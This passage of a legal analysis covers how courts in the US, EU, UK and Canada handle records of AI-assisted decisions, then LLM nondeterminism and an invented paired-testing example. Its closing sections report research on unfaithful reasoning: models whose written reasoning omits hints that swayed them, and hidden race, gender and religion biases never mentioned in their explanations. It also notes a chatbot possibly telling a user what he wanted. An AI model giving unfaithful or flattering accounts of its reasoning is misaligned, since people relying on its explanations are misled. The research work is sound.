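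Oliver added a second reason, which may matter more than Farrish's. Rule 26 requires an expert's report to include the basis for the expert's opinions, and Oliver held that this basis included the prompts used to choose Oreskes's documents. A party must disclose such material even if its opponent doesn't ask for it. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that fails to do so normally cannot use the information or the witness at trial, unless the failure was justified or harmless. This applies even if no one proves that the party meant to hide anything. A party without a prompt log could therefore lose its expert, although Oliver's ruling only enforced the duty to disclose and did not exclude Oreskes's testimony.

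An insurer has no comparable duty to attach its prompts to a denial letter. On Oliver's reading, an expert who uses AI to choose documents for a lawsuit must disclose more without being asked than a company that uses AI to choose which patients to review.

Courts have been less demanding about how parties use AI to find documents for their opponents. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), a federal court in California refused to make LinkedIn disclose details of its AI review because the plaintiffs had identified no specific failing, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026). The two rulings are compatible because Oreskes's choice of documents shaped testimony that a jury might hear. But without details of the review, a plaintiff who suspects that an opponent's AI tool missed important emails will have trouble identifying a specific failing.

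Keeping prompts can also hurt the side that kept them. In a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, an expert for the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT to help write his report. His surviving prompts showed how he had used it, and Koebler (2026) took the headline *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* from one of them. CBS News reported that the expert's use of AI backfired at trial (*Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, 2026). Arnold & Porter (2026) advised lawyers to preserve their experts' prompts from the beginning. Lawyers will have more reason to take that advice if judges exclude experts who have no record of their prompts.

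### American laws that move the burden

The strongest American precedent for penalising a missing record is a wage case, *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946). Federal law requires employers to record many employees' hours. The Supreme Court held that when an employer has not kept proper records, workers need only prove that they did unpaid work and give enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how much. The employer must then produce precise figures or show that the estimate is unreasonable. The Court did not want an employer to benefit from its own failure to keep records, and it did not require the workers to prove the failure was deliberate.

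Discrimination law shifts the burden of proof for a different reason. A disparate-impact claim concerns a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a rejected applicant must first identify the practice and prove, usually with statistics, that it caused the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less harm.

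An employer with poor records may have to defend its whole hiring process. Title VII normally requires an applicant to challenge a particular part of the process, but she can challenge all of it if she shows that the parts cannot be separated for analysis. She has a good argument that they cannot if nobody recorded how much an AI score contributed to each rejection. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 also let the agencies infer an adverse impact when an employer had failed to keep the required data on its hiring results and had too few workers from the group in question.

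The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley is doing over Workday's software. But they have to pay for their own statisticians, and they need the outcomes for thousands of applicants before any burden of proof shifts to the employer.

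### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has gone further, but only for certain kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. National laws implementing it must cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under Article 9, an injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. This is a large change for countries where parties must normally prove their cases from their own files.

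Article 10 gives the disclosure rule its force. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if any of these is true:

- the manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence the court ordered
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use

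The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the disposal" of the manufacturer, so on its own it would leave the same gap as Rule 37(e) when no log was ever made. The directive closes part of that gap through safety requirements. According to its preamble, a court should also presume a defect where a product lacks the logging capability the law required. But for most high-risk AI systems, the EU's own logging duty does not begin until December 2027.

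The directive would not cover most of the people in American disputes over AI-assisted decisions. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they did not use for work. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. A hospital patient injured by faulty dosing software can therefore sue its manufacturer under the directive, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment model cannot. The directive also does not make an insurer or employer liable merely for using someone else's defective model.

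A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of those cases. The AI Liability Directive applied to fault-based claims, including discrimination claims, against both users and makers of AI systems. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, if a defendant refused, presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. In some cases courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

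### England's presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which favours whoever owns the computer. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the machine had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had criticised this requirement as impractical and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and courts went back to the older presumption.

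The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many branches, were responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon.

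A subpostmaster had to point to evidence of a fault to overcome the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held almost all of that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon's faults. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

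In 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters sued together, the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was not "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 and held that the Post Office had neither investigated properly nor disclosed what it knew. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

The Post Office's failure to disclose Horizon's known faults also contributed to these convictions, because defence lawyers could have used those faults to challenge the system despite the presumption that it was reliable. But the presumption made concealment far more effective, since a prosecutor who disclosed nothing could still rely on Horizon's output. Records had survived, but they were little use to the defendants while courts did not require the prosecutor to prove first that the system was reliable.

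In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a two-stage procedure. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose material such as known errors, security audits and changes to the system. If that material raised real doubts, the party would have to prove that the system was reliable. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly, and suggested that any change exclude routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. It is not confirmed whether a new law will follow.

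### Should a missing log decide the case?

The most developed proposal for penalizing missing logs came from a group of legal experts that advised the European Commission in 2019. They recommended "logging by design", under which producers would have to build recording into a technology when the records would typically be needed to establish what went wrong. If a log was missing, or a victim could not get reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever the log should have proved unless the producer proved otherwise.

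That penalty is narrow. If the missing log would have shown whether a doctor saw the model's estimate before he signed a denial, the court would presume that he did. The patient would still have to prove that her insurance documents promised an independent medical decision, and the insurer could respond with the doctor's notes or testimony. An insurer with a good case could therefore still win despite careless record-keeping.

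A harsher remedy would be to void the decision. French law already does this for a related failure, when the notice of a fully automated administrative decision does not mention that an algorithm made it. Voiding suits someone whose benefits the state has cut, because she gets the earlier amount back. It does much less for a rejected job applicant, who would still not have the job. If a court voided a contract award over a missing log, it would punish the winning company for the government's failure, even if the evaluation was fair.

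The most common objection to keeping logs is their cost, of which storage is a small part. A 300-page plain-text prompt takes up about one megabyte, so a million decisions with prompts that long would fill about a terabyte. Storing that much costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. Security, staff training and searches during lawsuits cost far more, and a company has to pay for them whether it keeps the log by choice or under threat of a penalty.

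A large insurer can bear those costs more easily than a small town whose housing officer occasionally asks a chatbot to compare two applications. The town could copy the prompt and answer into the case file, but it could not reconstruct the model's exact version and settings. The experts' proposal allowed for this by requiring logs only where they were proportionate to the risks and costs. A court could also limit the penalty to organisations that already had a clear duty to keep the log when they made the decision, as employers did in the wage cases.

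The privacy objection is harder to answer. Logs of AI-assisted decisions contain medical histories, criminal records and family details, and an organisation that fears a penalty will tend to keep too much for too long. The ChatGPT order shows what can happen when a legal demand covers everything a system produces. A penalty tied to individual decisions would require an organisation to keep only what it used to decide about a particular person, and only until that person's deadline to sue has passed.

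On balance, a presumption that the organisation can rebut is the better penalty, and courts should void only decisions they can simply reverse. Neither penalty would help someone who cannot show that a model was involved. An insurer that kept no log and never mentioned AI could deny having used it, and so avoid the presumption faced by an insurer that admitted using AI but logged it badly. For the penalty to work, lawmakers would also have to require organisations to tell people when they use AI to make decisions about them.

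## What records can people obtain outside the United States?

Most countries give people who sue much less access to evidence than American discovery does. A German court can order a company to produce a particular document, but the person suing cannot demand whole categories of documents or question employees under oath before trial. English civil courts make each side disclose documents that harm its own case, though English lawyers rarely take depositions. In France, a judge can order a company to hand over evidence before a suit begins if the person asking has a legitimate reason, which is a better way to find out whether one has a claim than America's Rule 27.

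The European Union partly makes up for narrow discovery by giving people a right to request information without filing a lawsuit. They can ask a company or public body for the data it holds about them and, in some cases, for an explanation of an automated decision. The organisation normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex, and usually cannot charge a fee.

### Two rights in one article

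Both rights come from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The broader one is the right to a copy of one's personal data. European courts treat assessments of a person as personal data, so the copy should include a model's estimate that a patient will go home in 16.4 days, even if a doctor made the final decision. But the organisation only has to supply the data it still holds.

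Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also find out about "the existence of automated decision-making" and get "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with its likely consequences for them. This right is tied to Article 22, which forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

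People may use their rights under the GDPR to prepare a lawsuit. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a malpractice claim. A company that loses a government contract has no such right, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That limit could have made the right almost useless, since an organisation can nearly always find an employee to sign a decision. Two CJEU judgments on credit scores made it harder to avoid the right this way.

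### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts. In 2018 a bank refused a €5,000 loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96% for her. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the decisions.

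OQ therefore could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but said it had made no decision, while the bank had made the decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU resolved this problem by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

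OQ's case then went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in late 2025. The ruling requires SCHUFA to identify the data it used, rank the factors by influence and explain how changes in them would have altered the score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk, but it can keep its formula secret. The judges rejected the bank's argument that the score was only one factor among many, because the bank used a scoring model specially developed for this type of loan.

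More than seven years after the refusal, OQ won a court order against the regulator. It required Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA but let him choose how, according to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce. The court also allowed an appeal.

### What an explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information that made her look like a very good risk. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

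An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to check the agency's answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it.

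The judges suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the agency might say that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. That would help her decide whether to complain about an error, but it would be much less useful for detecting discrimination, since address history could be a proxy for nationality and she would see only her own result. She would also have to trust that the explanation was true, and the agency's first answer had not matched the score it gave the operator. The CJEU held that CK was entitled to the profile the agency had actually used and to an explanation of why the two differed.

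A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation just because it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. The judges rejected an Austrian law that generally blocked access in such cases. This procedure costs the person less than an American protective order, under which her own lawyers and experts examine the material. It may also be a weaker check, because the only outsider who sees how the model works could be a judge with no training in statistics.

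CK had held a final order for an explanation since October 2019, but Vienna's city council had refused to enforce it. The CJEU sent the case back to the Vienna court, and what she eventually received is unconfirmed.

### Who must prove that the score mattered?

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a rejected customer had to show that the lender had relied heavily on the score, but she could not see the lender's files. Some courts made this very difficult to show. OLG Bamberg, an appeal court in Bavaria, took the view in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that producing or transmitting a score was not enough, and that the automated decision had to take effect without anyone else intervening on their own responsibility.

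Germany's Federal Court of Justice set an easier test on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that a customer need only show that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that an unfavourable decision on a contract followed at about the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was largely responsible unless SCHUFA rebuts this. SCHUFA's argument that the law requires banks to assess customers themselves failed, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

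This presumption would have helped the American patients. If it applied to nH Predict, a patient could show that the tool had produced an estimate and that her coverage had ended around the predicted date. UnitedHealth would then have to prove that its doctors had decided independently.

In 2023, SCHUFA had sent the claimant a letter that rated types of data from "++" to "--" and listed the probabilities it had given to companies. For enquiries from a single bank, these ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation. The court also held that if he was entitled to an explanation, SCHUFA had to tell him how it arrived at its ratings, how it weighted the types of data against each other, and why his scores varied so much.

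But the court overturned the ruling in his favour, along with three similar ones, because the lower court had not asked whether the scores had harmed anyone. SCHUFA owes no further information for now, and the appeal court in Dresden must decide how much the company will have to disclose (Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), had also annulled a ruling on access in June, and it too makes the right of access depend on a decision that significantly affects the person.

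Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can examine a scoring system only after it has led to their being refused a loan or a flat. She has a point, since someone who could check the weighting before applying might get an error corrected first. Article 15(1)(h) also requires an explanation "at least" for decisions under Article 22, which leaves room for a wider right. But people can still ask for the data itself at any time, and most factual errors would show up there.

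SCHUFA has been replacing its old score, which could draw on more than 250 factors, with one that customers can calculate themselves by adding up points for twelve published criteria. The Wiesbaden judges cited the planned change as a reason to doubt that the old method needed so much secrecy. A model this simple makes most of the legal argument unnecessary, though it may predict less accurately.

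### Have the EU's amendments changed these rights?

The Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act but not Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act's own right to an explanation, once it applies, will not require a decision to be fully automated.

A separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would change the GDPR itself by rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let organisations refuse or charge for access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. That second change could seriously affect people gathering evidence for a lawsuit, because an employer might call their requests abusive. It is unconfirmed whether the proposal has been adopted, and the German court applied the existing rules in October 2026. A new German law on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, too recently for any court to have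 interpreted it.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber's drivers tested the word "solely" in a dispute where one company both ran the software and made the decision. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged possible fraud. When the drivers asked for an explanation, Uber replied that the decisions were not automated, because specialist staff in Kraków had investigated each case. A district court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, accepted this argument in 2021.

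In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement in its decisions to dismiss drivers was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them, and Uber had provided no evidence of the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge. The burden of proof fell on Uber, which held the evidence of its own review. When it did not produce enough, the court treated the decisions as automated.

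The court ordered Uber to explain the factors behind the deactivations so that the drivers could contest them. In a related case, it required Uber to explain how the app assigned rides and set prices. Ola, a smaller ride-hailing company, had to explain how it used drivers' data to calculate a fraud probability score and an earnings profile that affected the work they were offered. Both companies had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help drivers cheat. The court did not think they had justified withholding everything.

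In October 2023 the district court found that Uber still had not properly explained two of the deactivations and set the penalties it owed at €584,000. Without daily penalties, a company may find it cheaper to send vague answers than full ones.

### Britain: the duty of candour

Britain kept the GDPR's access rights when it left the EU, but a 2025 Act relaxed the limits on automated decisions. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Approval by a clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading it should not count as meaningful involvement, but the person affected will often need records of the clerk's work to show that this happened.

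People challenging a public body can also rely on its duty of candour. In judicial review, where a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, the body must fully explain the relevant facts and its reasoning, including facts that harm its case. The challenger must normally start within three months and needs the court's permission to proceed. Judges can order disclosure of specific documents but usually rely on the body's account. The duty covers a model's part in the decision, whether or not an official signed it.

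The duty of candour works only if officials are honest and know how their own system operates. In 2022 the High Court found that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had breached this duty in a case about the seizure of migrants' phones. The ministry had at first denied having the policy that the migrants were challenging.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of facial recognition in public places. The software's maker would not reveal what images it had used for training, so the police could not tell whether the software misidentified women or ethnic minorities more often. The Court of Appeal held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its legal duty to look into possible discrimination. The missing records therefore counted against the police, and Bridges won on this point without proving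 that the software was biased.

A government can still avoid disclosure by abandoning the tool being challenged. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged a Home Office tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups partly by nationality. The Home Office scrapped the tool days before having to defend it in court, so no judge ruled on how it worked.

### Asking the Home Office about its algorithm

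Anyone can look up some official tools in the UK government's algorithm register, which describes what each tool does and how staff use it. Registration became compulsory for central departments in February 2024, though by policy rather than by law, and with exemptions. In January 2025 the register had only 33 entries.

People can use freedom of information requests to get records about tools that aren't listed. Privacy International, a London charity, spent about a year trying to get documents on a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. The Home Office eventually released manuals and impact assessments, with many passages blacked out. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that the system uses data that can include ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions, and recommends what officials should do next in a person's case, such as pursuing removal from the country.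 The people whose cases it processes are not specifically told about it.

The manuals also show that officials had to give a written explanation to reject a recommendation but could accept one with a click. The Home Office says that the system only helps to prioritise work and that a person reviews each recommendation. Even if that is true, the design makes accepting a recommendation quicker than rejecting it, and it doesn't require officials to record their reasons for accepting one, which are the reasons someone facing removal would most need.

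A migrant's lawyer could use these manuals to ask by name for the recommendation in the client's case, through a data access request or judicial review. The freedom of information request could not produce that recommendation, because the request covers documents about the system and not other people's personal files.

The benefits department has also released useful evidence this way. It uses machine learning to find possible fraud in requests for advance payments. Its fairness analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained in 2024, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the system flagged. The department removed the details of which groups were affected, saying they could help fraudsters. A claimant therefore knows that the system treats some groups differently but not whether she belongs to one of them.

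### Canada and the Chinook spreadsheets

Canadian visa officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018. It displays details from many applications in a spreadsheet so officers can work through them faster, and it helps them produce standard wording for refusals. Canada's immigration department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. The department copies officers' notes into its main case system but does not keep the spreadsheets.

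A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision but first needs the court's permission. The department normally supplies only its reasons at that stage. If the court agrees to hear the case, the department must produce a certified record of the relevant papers in its possession, which would not include a spreadsheet it has already deleted.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the decision. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although this does not match the department's description of Chinook. He found that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to judge whether it was reasonable on the record, whether or not AI was involved. To hold otherwise, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance". He did not require the department to add anything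 about the software to the record.

The court requires adequate reasons. In *Patel v. Canada* (2020), it set aside the refusal of a study permit and held that a visa office's heavy workload did not excuse an officer from responding to the evidence. This protects an applicant whose refusal ignores her bank statements, but it does little for someone who suspects that officers rejected hundreds of people with the same paragraph, because the record in her case contains only her own file.

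Since July 2025 the department has attached officers' notes to many refusal letters, so applicants no longer have to file an access request and wait weeks for them. The notes don't show how long the officer spent on the application or what the spreadsheet highlighted.

Applicants could answer more of these questions if Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applied to Chinook. The directive covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments must publish an impact assessment for each system, tell people that it is in use, and give meaningful explanations for refusals. For the riskiest uses, a human must make the final decision. But the immigration department treats Chinook as a display tool outside the directive. The directive is also an instruction to departments, not a statute, so applicants probably cannot enforce it directly.

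### The routes compared

| Route | Who can ask | What triggers it | What comes back | How long it takes | Does a nominal human sign-off defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: copy of data | Any individual | A request | Personal data still held, including scores | One to three months | No |
| EU: explanation | The person affected | An automated decision with serious effects | Data used, criteria and weighting, but no formula | One to three months in theory; over seven years for OQ | Not if the score largely settled the matter or the review was symbolic |
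| Britain: judicial review | The person affected, with permission | A challenge to a public body, normally within three months | The body's account and key documents | Usually months | No |
| Britain: information request | Anyone | A request to a public body | Documents about the tool, often redacted | 20 working days in theory; about a year for Privacy International | No |
| Canada: judicial review | A refused applicant, with permission | A challenge to the refusal | Reasons, then the department's file | Often a year or more | Largely, after *Haghshenas* |
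| Canada: federal directive | Nobody needs to ask | A refusal involving a covered system | An explanation; the impact assessment is public | With the decision | No, but departments decide which tools are covered |
| United States: civil discovery | A party to a lawsuit | A claim that survives dismissal | Internal documents, data and testimony | Often years | No, if the model is relevant to the claim |

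Someone suing abroad can sometimes use American discovery. A federal statute, Section 1782, allows a US district court to order a person or company in its district to provide documents or testimony for a foreign court case. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can order this discovery even if the foreign country would not allow it, though judges can refuse requests that are too burdensome or are meant to get around foreign limits on evidence.

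The statute is most useful against a company that is not a party to the foreign case. For example, a German employer might use a model from a vendor in California to reject an applicant. The applicant could ask the employer for her data under Article 15, sue it in Germany, and ask a court in California to order the vendor to produce its logs. She would need American lawyers, and she would have to act before the vendor deletes the logs on its normal schedule, which could easily happen before the employer answers her data request.

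## Can the surviving records show why a model decided as it did?

Suppose the German applicant gets the vendor's logs before the vendor deletes them, and they contain her CV, the employer's instructions and the model's answer, "not recommended". If the logs are complete, her lawyer can use them to establish what the model received and returned. They can also help to establish whether the model would give the same answer again, if somebody kept the model version and its settings, but they are poor evidence of why it gave that answer.

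Many claims, like those of the humanities scholars and UnitedHealth's patients, can succeed without evidence of why the model answered as it did. But an applicant who alleges that a model rejected her because of her age needs that evidence.

### Why the same prompt can produce a different answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At ordinary settings, the same borderline application could get a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next.

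The model may also have changed, because vendors update and retire models, sometimes under the same product name.

A model's answer also depends on text that the user doesn't type for that question. This includes the vendor's system instructions, which the vendor can change at any time, and, in a chat, the earlier questions and answers. Judge McMahon suggested that ChatGPT inferred from Justin Fox's repeated requests what he wanted to hear. That could have happened if he entered many grants in one conversation, but it is much less likely if he opened a new conversation for each grant and the product carried nothing over. A spreadsheet of descriptions and answers would look the same in both cases.

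Even if none of this changes, rounding can alter the answer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total, and a model performs billions of such operations to produce one answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

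Vendors process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware divides up each sum. The answer a customer gets can therefore depend on how busy the server was at the time, which ordinary logs don't record.

In September 2025 the company tested how much difference this makes. It gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token and so should produce the same text each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the standard calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000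 answers matched.

Those answers were about 1,000 tokens long. A plain yes or no has fewer places to diverge, so a clear-cut application would probably get the same result nearly every time. Results are less predictable for borderline applications and for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a small rounding difference early in the reasoning can change the rest of the reasoning and sometimes the answer. Changing the number or type of graphics chips can have the same effect, so even a vendor that kept the old model may fail to reproduce an old answer on new machines.

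### Can vendors make the answers repeatable?

A model can be made to repeat a run exactly, but it then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab's improved version took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that normally took 26. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a popular program for running models. SGLang also let users fix the "seed", the number that determines the model's random choices, so that a run could be repeated exactly even at ordinary temperature settings.

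Making answers repeatable can slow a shared server even more. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which making just one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable cut the server's total output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why engineers mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (August 2026) proposes avoiding much of the slowdown by changing how the server schedules requests, but notes that standard server software can still give answers that depend on the batch.

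An insurer would have to switch on a repeatable mode before it made the decision. If it does so only after a patient sues, the new runs will match one another but may not match the original.

A company that saved the original output doesn't need to reproduce it to prove what it was. Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how stable the answer was. If a model recommends ending a patient's care in 55 runs out of 100, the patient can argue that the insurer relied on something close to a coin toss. Simpler tools rarely vary this much between runs. A program that scores claims with fixed weights should return the same number every time, as long as someone kept the program and the inputs.

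### What are a model's stated reasons worth?

A lawyer who finds an explanation in the log can't assume that it was the reason for the answer. Fox asked ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and then explain briefly. A language model produces its text in order, so the "yes" came before the explanation. Unless the model had already done hidden reasoning, the explanation could not have caused the answer. Asking the model afterwards why it said yes is no better, because it then writes new text with no record of the calculation behind the old answer.

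Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but it can omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that someone favours one option. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises 2025 tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

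Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six types of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, a newer model from DeepSeek. The average was 53.9% for hints that encouraged a model to agree with someone. If ChatGPT was trying to please Fox, as McMahon suspected, its explanations were therefore a poor source of evidence for that.

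Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so an employer could save everything on its screen and still lack the more informative preliminary reasoning. Even the full reasoning can mislead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

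These percentages are rough, since the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases in three ways. Exam questions with planted hints are also quite unlike insurance claims. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a test closer to a real decision, in which models screened CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. One model changed its decision on 63 CVs when the signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

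Newer models can also do more of their work without writing any reasoning down, so future logs may contain less of it.

Stated reasons can still be useful to a claimant. If a model's reasoning notes that an applicant is 58 and might retire soon, that is good evidence that her age counted against her, but reasoning that doesn't mention her age is weak evidence that it made no difference.

### Changing one fact at a time

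A better way to find out whether a fact affected the answer is to change that fact. A tester copies a real application, changes one fact in the copy, and gives both versions to the model. After doing this with many applications, the tester compares how often each version succeeds.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this method and applied it to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one test, they added a sentence about religion to 2,500 invented loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed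 by good credit in the other.

A bias may favour a different group than the claimant expects. Where the hiring tests found unexplained effects of race or gender, those effects mostly favoured Black and female candidates, so the method could also support a claim by a white or male applicant.

The grants case offers a good example of how such a test could work. McMahon compared real projects, but they differed in more than one way. **The test below is invented, and so are all its numbers.**

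An expert takes 400 short grant descriptions that name an ethnic group. She writes two versions of each, identical except that one says "Chinese American" and the other "Irish American". She puts all 800 to the same version of ChatGPT with Fox's question, each in a new conversation, and gets these results:

| | Chinese American version: yes | Chinese American version: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Irish American version: yes** | 88 | 12 |
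| **Irish American version: no** | 172 | 128 |

ChatGPT answers yes to 260 of the Chinese American versions (65%) and 100 of the Irish American ones (25%), a difference of 40 percentage points. Only the 184 pairs with different answers are evidence of an effect. If the group made no difference, the Chinese American version should get the yes in about half of these pairs. It gets the yes in 172 of them, and the Irish American version gets it in 12.

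With *b* = 172, *c* = 12 and *n* = 400 pairs, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

*1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = 1.96 × √120 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.054*

The true difference is therefore probably between about 35 and 45 points. With 25 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be about 21 points, still small enough to detect an effect this large. But a test with 400 pairs could easily miss a difference as small as the one in the loan test.

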